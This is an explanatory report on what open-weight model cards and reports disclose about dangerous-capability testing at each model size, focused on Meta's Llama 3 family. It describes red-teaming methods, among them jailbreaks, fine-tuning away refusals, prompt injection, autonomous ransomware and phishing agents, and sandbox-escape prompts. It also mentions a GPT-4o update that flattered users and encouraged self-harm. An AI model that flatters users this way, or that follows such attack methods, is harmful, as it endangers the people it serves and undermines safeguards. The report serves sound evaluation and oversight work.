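# What open model cards disclose about dangerous-capability testing at each model size

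## What is a dangerous-capability test, and where are the results published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify after accepting a licence. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba have all released open-weight models, usually in several sizes at a time. Before a release, some developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something severely harmful or help a person do it, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The results they publish often cover only one of the sizes, although the public can download all of them.

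"Open-weight" is a broader term than "open source". Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, does not class Llama as open source.

### Families, sizes and irreversible release

A model family is the set of models that a developer releases under one name and generation. Its members differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters, and their names usually include a rounded count. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller. Size largely determines where a model can run. The 120b needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Meta, in its 2024 model card for Llama 3.2 1B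 and 3B, expects people to use those two models on mobile phones. Small models are also popular. The hosting site Hugging Face has shown about 1.46 million downloads of Llama 3.2 1B in one month. Members of a family may also be related by training. Meta trained the 1B and 3B partly on the outputs of its larger 8B and 70B models, a technique called distillation.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but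 anyone with a copy could still run and share it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an update to an open-weight model works only for those who choose to install it.

Safeguards are just as hard to keep in place. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters around it and undo its trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Researchers have built defences against this, but according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse them. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident. Tests before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because they inform the release decision, which is the last one the developer controls.

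### Three kinds of document

The model card is the oldest type of document in which results appear. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed it as a short document to accompany a trained model, listing its intended uses and breaking down test results by conditions such as age, sex and skin type, because the concern then was uneven performance across groups of people. Cards have since grown to cover more topics. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B covers training data, energy use, benchmark scores and intended uses, and has a section on "critical risks" that includes weapons and cyberattacks. Companies use the terms loosely and also publish "system cards" and "safety cards". OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models.

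A technical report is the longer paper in which a developer describes a model family's architecture, data, training stages and benchmark results, sometimes with a chapter on safety.

A safety framework is a company's policy for severe risks. It usually commits the company to apply certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain capability threshold. Safety-framework reports, a newer type of document, show how a company applied its policy to one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the harm scenarios that the company considered, the threshold for each type of risk, and the test results, and concludes that the model reached none of the thresholds. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also combines test results with the reasons for the launch decision. Both reports cover models that the companies offer through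 their own services. For gpt-oss, OpenAI put the equivalent material in the model card.

Evidence about one model family is often spread across these documents, partly because they serve different readers and partly because developers reuse earlier work. Meta's Llama 3.2 card refers readers to the Llama 3 paper for its safety training and to the Llama 3.1 card for other considerations. OpenAI put the details of its simulated attacks on gpt-oss in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Google DeepMind says on its safety pages that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards contain summaries. Someone who reads only the card may find a conclusion without the method, or miss a test altogether. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, addresses this by giving credit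 only for what a single document contains.

Some gaps remain even after collecting all the documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that companies tend to publish evaluations but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the index changed many of its questions and added companies. Those changes less easily explain why three large open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

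### What the tests measure

Most dangerous-capability testing falls into three domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), to which Meta adds explosives (CBRNE). The second is cyberattack. Nearly all published company frameworks set thresholds for both, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The third, autonomy, is less clearly defined. It concerns whether a model can pursue long tasks unaided, such as acquiring resources, copying itself or doing AI research. OpenAI tests for "AI self-improvement", Google DeepMind for "machine learning R&D" and Meta for "loss of control", which are overlapping but different categories.

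Multiple-choice knowledge tests measure whether a model can pick out the right answer to a technical question, such as why a virology experiment failed. They are easy to run and score. Google DeepMind treats them only as a high-level signal because the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. The format can also make a model look more capable than it is. In OpenAI's tests of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63% on a multiple-choice set. But on a set where the model had to write its own answer, every model fell short of the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%. The comparison is rough because the two sets used different questions and experts.

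Capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. The "flag" is a hidden string of text, and recovering it proves that the attack worked. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, graded from high-school to professional level, and gave the model a Linux computer with hacking tools. Attackers can usually try again, so success over several attempts is a suitable measure. OpenAI let the model attempt each challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

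A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests one problem in isolation, while a simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can plan an intrusion and link the steps together. OpenAI used five scenarios, including an online shop with a vulnerable database. In the basic setting, the model received only a goal and a login key. No model solved any of the scenarios, even with hints.

Agent tasks measure whether a model with tools can finish a long piece of work on its own. In the autonomy domain, this work is often software engineering or AI research. OpenAI asked models to replicate published AI papers from scratch. It also asked them to reproduce code changes its employees had made, and used hidden tests to check the results.

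Uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model to a group who do it with ordinary means such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the uplift. Google DeepMind drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without language models. Such trials are slow and expensive, but of these methods, only they directly observe whether a model makes a person more capable, which is the question behind most worries about weapons.

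A low score on any of these tests may understate what the model can do, because testers can fail to bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that ability through better prompts, tools or further training. OpenAI describes its own cyber results as probable lower bounds for this reason. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, says such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

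### Capability and refusal

Refusal testing, by contrast, measures whether a model declines harmful requests. For example, a hypothetical model might decline 95 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. Someone then fine-tunes it for an afternoon until it stops declining, and it answers 70 of the same 100 questions correctly. The model already had that knowledge before the fine-tuning, so a developer that published only the refusal result would have disclosed nothing about the model's capability.

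*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) calculates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability, which the researchers estimate from harmless questions on related subjects. If the invented model's ability is 0.70, its effective dangerous capability is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 with refusals in place and 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70 without them. The researchers call the difference the safety gap. The gap grew with model size in the two families they studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

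Whether capability or refusal results matter more depends on how the developer releases the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compare the four combinations of capability and refusal. A model that has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably may be acceptable behind a company's own interface, with restrictions, but they consider it clearly unsafe to release with open weights. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to release either way, even if it refuses unreliably. For open weights, then, safety depends on capability, and refusal results mainly show how well the developer's safety training works on ordinary users. In its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, for example, Meta (2026) could not rule out that the model without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and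 biological weapons and for cyberattack. It released the model because it judged that safeguards brought the remaining risk down to moderate or lower, a judgment that holds only while the safeguards stay on.

To measure capability, testers have to bypass or remove the model's refusals. They may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, or train a "helpful-only" version of the model that complies with every request. In malicious fine-tuning, the developer acts as an attacker would, both removing refusals and training the model on material that should make it better at the harmful task.

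### Four ways to treat a size

A developer's documents can treat each size in a family in one of four ways.

| Treatment of the size | What the developer has published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, with results reported | A result that names the size | OpenAI on the biological and cyber capabilities of gpt-oss-120b |
| Covered by a stated extension of results | No test of this size, but an explicit claim that tests of another model apply to it | Meta on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, citing weapons tests of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B |
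| Covered only by implication | A result for "the model" or "the models", with no size given | OpenAI on "the gpt-oss models" and AI self-improvement |
| Not mentioned | Nothing about this size for the test in question | gpt-oss-20b in OpenAI's account of malicious fine-tuning |

A single document can report on a model differently from test to test. OpenAI gives refusal and jailbreak results for gpt-oss-20b by name, includes it at most implicitly under self-improvement, and leaves it out of the account of malicious fine-tuning.

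When a developer states that one model's test results also apply to another, the support for that claim varies a good deal. Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and applied the results to the final version after comparing their general capabilities and finding no material change. It also ran some further CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution. A developer may also base the claim only on the other model being smaller. Implied claims are even harder to assess, because a phrase such as "the gpt-oss models" may mean that the developer tested both sizes, or that it tested one and used imprecise wording.

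Where the named documents contain nothing about a size, the correct finding is that they disclose no testing at that size. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the developer ran a test. The company may have kept the results internal or published them elsewhere. It may also have had good reason to withhold details. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to omit information that could help an attacker, show it to an independent body instead, and say in the document that they have done so. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell a withheld result from a test that never took place, and has no grounds for assuming that an unpublished result was reassuring.

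## Which Llama 3 sizes did Meta test for weapons and cyberattack risks?

For Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024, Meta reported chemical and biological weapons results for the 70B and 405B, and most of its offensive cyber results also concern those two sizes. It disclosed very little about how much the 8B could help an attacker. The 405B was new in that release, while the 8B and 70B were updated versions of models Meta had released on 18 April. The evidence is spread over model cards, a technical report, two cybersecurity papers and two blog posts, and Meta did not name the same sizes in all of them.

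### The April release

In the April card, which covers both the 8B and the 70B, Meta says it repeatedly checked the safety of the model's responses on CBRNE risks during training. It also had outside experts run an uplift test, with web search as the comparison. Meta did not report the test's result or the number of participants, and it wrote only "the model" without saying which size was tested.

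Meta tested Llama 3 for cybersecurity risks using two tests from CyberSecEval, its own suite of security benchmarks. One counts how often the model writes insecure code when used as a programming assistant. The other measures refusal by counting how often the model complies with requests for help with an attack. Neither test measures the model's offensive ability. According to the card, Llama 3 was as safe as models of similar coding ability, or safer.

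*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which Meta's researchers published on the same day, comes closer to measuring offensive ability. The researchers generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted vulnerability, and asked each model for an input that would exploit it. They generated the programs at random so that a model could not have memorised the answers, and each program came with a known solution. Most models failed to solve the puzzles completely, and those with stronger general coding ability scored better. The researchers list Llama 3 70B-Instruct among the models they evaluated, but summarise the exploitation results for the models as a group.

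Meta was still training its largest model at that point. In a blog post, Meta (2024) wrote that it would decide "when, whether, and how" to release a 400B model after further safety evaluations. The tests it published in July were therefore the ones meant to inform that decision.

### The chemical and biological study

Meta described its July uplift study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on the family. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Meta recruited people with relevant scientific or operational experience and formed low-skill teams, which had no formal training, and moderate-skill teams, which had some training and practical experience.

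Control teams could use the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDFs, run Python code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then graded every plan at each of the four stages on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds, and Meta pooled the grades into one score per plan.

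The teams with a model did not score significantly better than the control teams. Meta reports the same result when it analysed the 70B and 405B separately, and when it separated chemical from biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing "Llama 3 models" carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely. That phrase includes the 8B, although Meta does not mention any team that used it.

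Meta did not publish the figures needed to judge how strong this finding is. It ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and states that its sample was large enough. But it did not report the number of participants, the effect size it had planned for, or any scores. Two people produced each plan, so the study had half as many data points as participants, and dividing the teams by model size left even fewer for each comparison.

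A hypothetical study with 20 control teams and 20 model teams would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. If half of the model teams used the 70B and half used the 405B, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for a comparison of either group of ten with the controls to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. Meta's study may have been much larger, but its separate finding for the 70B is based on less data than its overall finding, and outsiders cannot tell how much less.

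Other studies have disclosed their numbers. A review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), lists 45 participants in a study by Mouton and colleagues and 100 in OpenAI's study of GPT-4, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither study found statistically significant uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives scores as well, for a trial in which ten novices used its Beam model and ten used another model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 6.6 in the Kimi group and 0.4 in the Beam group, but eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero, so three people earned all the points. Readers cannot check Meta's result in this way. Its finding of no significant uplift could mean that teams with and without the model scored about the same, or that teams with the model did noticeably better but the study was too small to be sure.

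It is also unclear whether the Llama models in the study still refused harmful requests, which could have held back the teams using them. Anthropic disclosed this detail for a later trial of its own, in which participants worked in groups of 8 to 10 and used a version of Claude without safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reaches a less reassuring conclusion about the 405B. The researchers held dialogues with it and two other models from 2024, judged that all three gave accurate instructions, and warned that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. Without a comparison group, these dialogues can show what the models know but not whether they provide uplift. Meta's study had the comparison needed to measure uplift, but very little of its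 data is public.

### Which sizes the weapons study covered

Meta's documents differ on which models it used in the study. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports separate findings for the 70B and 405B. The July model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), covers all three sizes in a single text and describes uplift testing of "Llama 3.1 models" without specifying a size or giving a result. Meta's blog post *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) names only the 405B and reports that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift". The later Llama 3.2 card again names the 70B and 405B.

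These accounts are compatible, since the blog post was mainly about the release of the 405B and the card is a summary. The technical report is the most detailed of the four documents and matches the later card, so Meta most likely tested the 70B and 405B. But someone who read only the July card could easily assume that the 8B was also tested, and someone who read only the blog post would not know that the 70B was tested. The card's heading also includes radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but the July documents describe uplift tests only for chemical and biological weapons.

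### Hacking with the 405B as an assistant

Meta disclosed far more about its cyber tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees that tested whether the 405B makes people better at breaking into computers. Half had experience in offensive security. The other 31, whom the researchers call novices, were technical staff without it.

Each participant attacked two practice machines on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with one hour for each. For the first machine, they had a search engine but no AI model. For the second, they also had a chat window to a version of the 405B model that Wan and colleagues call "unmoderated". The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. To check how far participants said they had progressed, the researchers compared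 their reports with the record of commands they had typed.

Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. Where they reached the same phase in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant in a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event. The p-value was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. A p-value of 0.34 means that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about a third of the time.

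Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, and the novices reported a significant drop in mental effort. Their survey answers were a poor guide to the measured time savings, with all correlations below 0.2. Experts were less impressed, and one complained that the model "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt".

#### What a study of this size could have missed

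The 405B may have helped even though the result was not significant. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was smaller than they wanted and that the study could detect only large effects. They do not say how large, but the novices' results allow a rough estimate.

The precision of a log-rank test depends mainly on the number of events, which here are the 32 + 39 = 71 phases the novices completed. Let *r* be the novices' rate of completing phases with the model divided by their rate without it. With two groups of similar size, the standard error of ln *r* is about 2/√71, or 0.237. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true value of ln *r* has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is 2.8 × 0.237 = 0.66, which corresponds to an *r* of e^0.66, or about 1.9.

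So the study could reliably detect an effect only if the 405B nearly doubled the novices' completion rate. If the model raised the rate by half, the chance of a significant result was only about 40%. If it raised the rate by a quarter, the chance was about 15%. A range calculated from the p-value of 0.34 shows that the novices' results fit anything from a slowdown of about a fifth to a doubling. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the phases as independent, although each person contributed several.

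A separate problem is that participants always used the model in the second hour, although Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first. Participants may have carried over techniques from the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. They may also have been tired or short of time, which would have the opposite effect, and one participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because people were watching. Fixing the order problem would have required half the participants to use the model first, not a larger sample.

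The machines were also easy: most user ratings fell in the three lowest of Hack The Box's ten difficulty categories. The model could not interact with the target directly, so participants had to copy text between the chat window and their terminal. The study supports the claim that access to the 405B did not greatly change what Meta's staff could do in an hour. It provides no direct evidence on the 8B or 70B, because no participants used those models.

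### The ransomware agent

In a second test, Wan and colleagues had each model try to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows server without a human operator. The model controlled a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with hacking tools. It wrote a command, received the output, and then wrote the next command, for 100 rounds.

The researchers deliberately made the target weak. One account had the password "Password123!", and the model's instructions included a short list of leaked passwords, one of which worked for another account. They completed 20 runs with the 70B, 23 with the 405B, 22 with GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Qwen2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The test had no human control group.

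The Llama models were good at scanning the network and finding open ports, and the 70B completed more than half of the challenges that the researchers rated low in sophistication. Both models mostly failed at later steps. They sometimes identified a vulnerability but could not choose and apply the right technique, and every attempt to execute an exploit failed. The 405B and GPT-4 Turbo moved data around the network, a later step in an attack, but no model succeeded at any challenge rated high-risk. Wan and colleagues concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents built on Llama 3.

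Twenty-odd runs can show that a model doesn't usually succeed, but they can't rule out occasional success. If a model fails in all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 23 runs, the limit is 12%. Even a rate of a few per cent could matter, because attackers can retry.

The researchers also used a simple setup. They compared three similar sets of instructions and kept the one that worked best, but they did not use prompting techniques that make a model plan or check its work, and they did not fine-tune the models for hacking. This would make the models look less capable, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who put in more effort might do better. A panel of three language models judged which challenges each run had completed. The researchers found that a model judge sometimes counted a challenge as completed when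 it was not, which would make the models look more capable.

### Phishing and exploitation puzzles

Spear-phishing means deceiving a specific person, for example into opening a malicious attachment. For this test, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of the Llama models, so refusals could not lower the scores. Another language model played the victim, with a made-up job, interests and background. The attacking model chatted with the victim and tried to reach its goal, and a judge model rated the attempt. Each attacking model was tested in 250 conversations.

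*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the judge counted 24% of the smaller 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the 405B's. If both percentages are based on the full 250 conversations, the 70B succeeded 60 times and the 405B 35 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison may be flawed because Llama 3 70B was both the judge and the victim, so when it was also the attacker, one model played all three parts. The 70B may be better at persuading a copy of itself, or may favour its own style when judging. Wan and colleagues had four people rate only 10 conversations per model, but these ratings agreed closely with the judge's (a correlation of 0.89). The human raters gave the 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, a little below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.90. None of the raters was the target of an attack, though, so the success rates apply only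 to simulated victims. Even with these doubts, the result is a reason not to assume that the largest model in a family is the most dangerous on every test.

The exploitation puzzles were the kind Bhatt and colleagues had introduced in April. The 405B scored highest of all the models compared, about 22% above GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues call this incremental progress rather than a breakthrough, partly because the puzzles are toy programs and real software is vastly larger. They write that they tested the "Llama 3 instruction tuned models", but their discussion of the results singles out only the 405B.

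Each model had to solve the puzzles from a single prompt without tools. Wan and colleagues cite Google's Naptime project, in which researchers improved results on the April benchmark by up to 20 times by giving models tools and a multi-step procedure. Those models were from OpenAI and Google, so the factor does not carry over directly to Llama, but the result suggests that the 405B's score was well below what a determined attacker could have achieved with the model.

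### What Meta measured on the smaller models

The other CyberSecEval tests concern people who build products with Llama. They measure whether the model writes unsafe code, whether others can manipulate it, and whether it refuses malicious requests. These are the only cyber tests where Meta's published findings mention the 8B model.

| Test in the July release | Sizes with a named result | What it measures |
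|---|---|---|
| Human hacking study | 405B | Help to an attacker |
| Ransomware agent | 70B, 405B | Offensive ability |
| Spear-phishing | 70B, 405B | Offensive ability |
| Exploitation puzzles | 405B | Offensive ability |
| Insecure code | 8B, 70B, 405B | Safety of the code the model writes |
| Prompt injection | 8B, 405B | Resistance to manipulation |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | 70B, 405B | Refusal |
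| Requests for help with attacks | None; results for the family | Refusal |

Larger models did worse in the insecure-code test. The 405B wrote insecure code in 38.57% of cases when instructed to write a program, and the 8B did so less often. Wan and colleagues connect this with earlier work in which more capable coding models also produced more insecure code. The result favours the 8B for a company choosing a programming assistant, but the test doesn't measure whether the 8B can find a flaw in someone else's code.

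Prompt injection is an attack on the model in which someone hides an instruction in a document or message so that the model follows it instead of its operator's instructions. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the 405B and 19% against the 8B. The paper's description of the method lists the 70B and 405B as the models tested, but its summary of findings lists the 405B and 8B.

The code interpreter results for the 405B are harder to reconcile. A code interpreter lets a model run the programs it writes, and the test measures how often the model agrees to run something malicious, such as a program that tries to escape from its restricted environment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports compliance rates of 10.4% for the 405B and 3.8% for the 70B. Wan and colleagues report 1% for the 405B on what appears to be the same set of prompts. Meta does not explain the difference, and anyone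 who cites either 405B figure should mention the other.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models for help with cyberattacks, and the Llama 3 family refused about as often as peer models. They recommend Llama Guard 3, an optional filter model that cut violations by 50.4% for the 405B and 53.9% for the 70B when it screened both inputs and outputs.

### Autonomy beyond cyberattacks

The ransomware agent test is the closest Meta came to evaluating autonomy. The April and July cards both cover CBRNE, child safety and cyberattacks as critical risks. Meta disclosed no test of whether a Llama 3 model of any size could copy itself, acquire resources or carry out AI research.

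The July card contains general benchmarks for using software tools, a skill that an autonomous agent would need. On API-Bank, the 8B scored 82.6, the 70B 90.0 and the 405B 92.0. On Gorilla, which is harder, they scored 8.2, 29.7 and 35.3. Meta presents these scores as measures of usefulness and draws no conclusion from them about risk. The benchmarks test whether a model calls a piece of software correctly, which is much less than an agent would need to pursue a goal over many hours.

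The table below sorts each size by the four treatments set out earlier. The cyber column includes only tests of offensive ability or help to an attacker. No cell contains a stated extension of results, because Meta did not state in either release's documents that a test of one size applied to another.

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy beyond cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
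| Llama 3 8B and 70B (April) | Covered only by implication; no result published | Covered only by implication (exploitation puzzles) | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Covered only by implication | Covered only by implication (exploitation puzzles); not mentioned in the other three tests | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tested, with results reported | Tested, with results reported (ransomware agent, phishing); not in the human hacking study | Not mentioned |
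| Llama 3.1 405B | Tested, with results reported | Tested, with results reported (all four tests) | Not mentioned |

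## How did Meta justify releasing smaller and later Llama models without repeating the tests?

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, two months after Llama 3.1, as two small text models (1B and 3B) and two larger models that also accept images (11B and 90B). Meta disclosed no new uplift or hacking study for any of them. It argued that the small models were weaker than ones it had already tested, and that the ability to read images added little risk. It offered no argument when it released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024. Some of its later open-weight models have test results of their own, but in August 2026 Meta was still inferring part of a small model's risk rating from a larger model.

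| Release | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy beyond cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | Stated extension from Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Stated extension from Llama 3.1 405B | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3.2 11B and 90B (September 2024) | New tests of the effect of image input; conclusion but no scores | Stated extension from Llama 3.1 | Not mentioned |
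| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | Covered only by implication | Covered only by implication | Not mentioned |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | New tests of Llama 4, size not named; no scores | New tests of Llama 4, size not named; conclusion but no scores | Not mentioned |
| Code World Model 32B (2025) | Tested, with results reported | Tested, with results reported | No capability test; behaviour tests only |
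| Muse Glimmer 30B (August 2026) | Tested, with results reported | Stated extension from Muse Spark 1.0 | Stated extension from Muse Spark 1.0 |

### "Determined" and "broadly believe"

In the card for the 1B and 3B models, Meta applies earlier testing to both weapons and hacking, but it addresses them separately and words the two claims differently. For CBRNE, it cites the uplift tests of the 70B and 405B and writes that it has "determined" that this testing also applies to the 1B and 3B, which it calls "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". For cyberattacks, it cites the human hacking study and the ransomware test, names only the 405B, and writes that "we broadly believe" the testing applies because the new models are smaller and less capable.

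"Determined" suggests that someone looked into the question and reached a finding, while "broadly believe" expresses a judgment that leaves room for exceptions. Meta does not explain the difference in the card. It reports no score for the 1B or 3B on any weapons or hacking test, and does not describe how it reached either conclusion. Both passages cite almost the same evidence, that the models are smaller and less capable. The CBRNE passage also calls them "derivatives", but Meta does not explain how a model's descent bears on its risk.

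Meta may have felt more confident about weapons because its July study had found no significant uplift at two model sizes. In the card's cyber passage, Meta relies on the 405B alone, although it had also run the ransomware and phishing tests on the 70B. The card doesn't mention phishing, where the 70B succeeded more often than the 405B. Of the July results, that one is the hardest to reconcile with an argument based on model size.

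Meta writes that the testing applies to the 1B and 3B models, but neither the Llama 3.2 card nor the Llama 3.1 card gives the results, so readers have to find them in the Llama 3 technical report. The study covered chemical and biological attacks, so it cannot support a conclusion about the radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons also included under the CBRNE heading.

In July, Meta did not extend its test results to the 8B model, although the argument it made in September for the 1B and 3B would apply to the 8B equally well. Its disclosure is therefore clearer for the two smaller models than for the 8B.

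Meta's *Connect 2024* (2024), a statement on responsible AI from the day of the Llama 3.2 release, probably does not fill this gap. In it, Meta writes that it evaluated each fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, which would include the 8B, against a range of risks including CBRNE. But Meta lists CBRNE with violent crime, child sexual exploitation and privacy, which are categories of harmful content, so it was probably describing how the models respond to harmful requests rather than how much uplift they provide. Meta also mentions risk assessments and red-teaming of the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models, but gives no findings about weapons.

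### What else the card contains about the small models

#### How Meta made them

Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning, which means cutting parts out of a trained network, and then used distillation from the 8B and 70B models to recover some of the lost performance. In distillation, the small models were trained on the larger models' logits, which are the scores a model gives to every possible next piece of text, not just the highest-scoring one.

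This history gives the CBRNE extension some support. A model that learns largely by imitating the 70B is unlikely to gain much dangerous knowledge that the 70B lacks, and the 70B was in the chemical and biological study. However, the small models are more than cut-down copies, because Meta also trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens from a new mix of public data and put them through several rounds of fine-tuning. One of their two teachers was the 8B, for which Meta had published no offensive results by name, and the card does not identify which model Meta pruned.

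The small models' training history provides less support for applying the cyberattack findings to them, because the 405B was not one of their teachers. Applying those findings depends entirely on the claim that the small models are less capable.

#### How capable they are

The card gives ordinary benchmark scores relevant to that claim for the 1B and 3B, but the only larger model it includes for comparison is the 8B. It has no scores for the 70B or 405B, the models whose tests Meta extends to the smaller ones. Scores for both are in the card for the later Llama 3.3, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. The 8B has identical scores in both cards on three benchmarks, including MATH and MGSM, which suggests that results on those three can be compared across the cards.

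Benchmark scores support Meta's description of the 1B and 3B models as less capable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1B scored 30.6 and the 3B 48.0, against 68.0 for the 70B and 73.8 for the 405B. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the four models scored 24.5, 58.2, 86.9 and 91.6 respectively. On GPQA, a test of difficult four-choice science questions, the 1B scored 27.2, where guessing would give about 25.

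The gap is smaller in using software tools, a skill that matters for an autonomous hacking agent. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL v2, the 3B scored 67.0 and the 405B 81.1. The 8B's score differs by about two points between the two cards, so this comparison is rougher. The 1B scored only 25.7. Meta makes the same claim about both small models, but this evidence supports it much better for the 1B. None of the benchmarks in the card tests programming, laboratory work or hacking.

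#### The "alignment profile"

Meta warns in the card that systems built on smaller models will have a "different alignment profile" from larger ones and will balance safety and helpfulness differently. It recommends lighter safeguards for phones and similar devices, such as a 1B version of Llama Guard 3.

The warning does not contradict the extension if the extension covers only capability. A small model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the 405B and still know too little to help an attacker. But Meta does not distinguish between capability and refusal behavior in the card. If small models behave differently, readers can't assume that the refusal results of the 70B or 405B apply to them.

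#### The compressed versions

After the release, Meta added four quantized models to the same card, two at each size. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, here mostly 4 bits each, so the model uses less memory and runs faster. On a OnePlus 12 phone, one quantized version of the 1B model produced about 50 tokens a second, compared with 19 for the original.

The compressed models' benchmark scores are mostly close to the originals or somewhat lower, which is good evidence that compression did not create a much stronger model. The 3B scored 63.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU before compression, and 62.0 and 62.4 after compression by the two methods. For one of these methods, however, Meta also ran two more rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a round of preference training. The 3B version made this way scored slightly higher than the original on MATH (49.2 against 48.0).

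Meta writes in its *Llama 3.2* documentation that the compressed models have "the same levels of trust and safety" as the rest of the Llama collection because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. It gives no safety results to support this. The card's CBRNE and cyber passages refer to the "1B and 3B models" and never mention the compressed versions, so they cover those versions only by implication.

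### Adding images to an older model

The 11B and 90B were smaller than a tested model, but they raised a different problem because they could interpret images, which Llama 3.1 could not. For example, someone could show them a photograph of laboratory equipment and ask what was wrong with the set-up.

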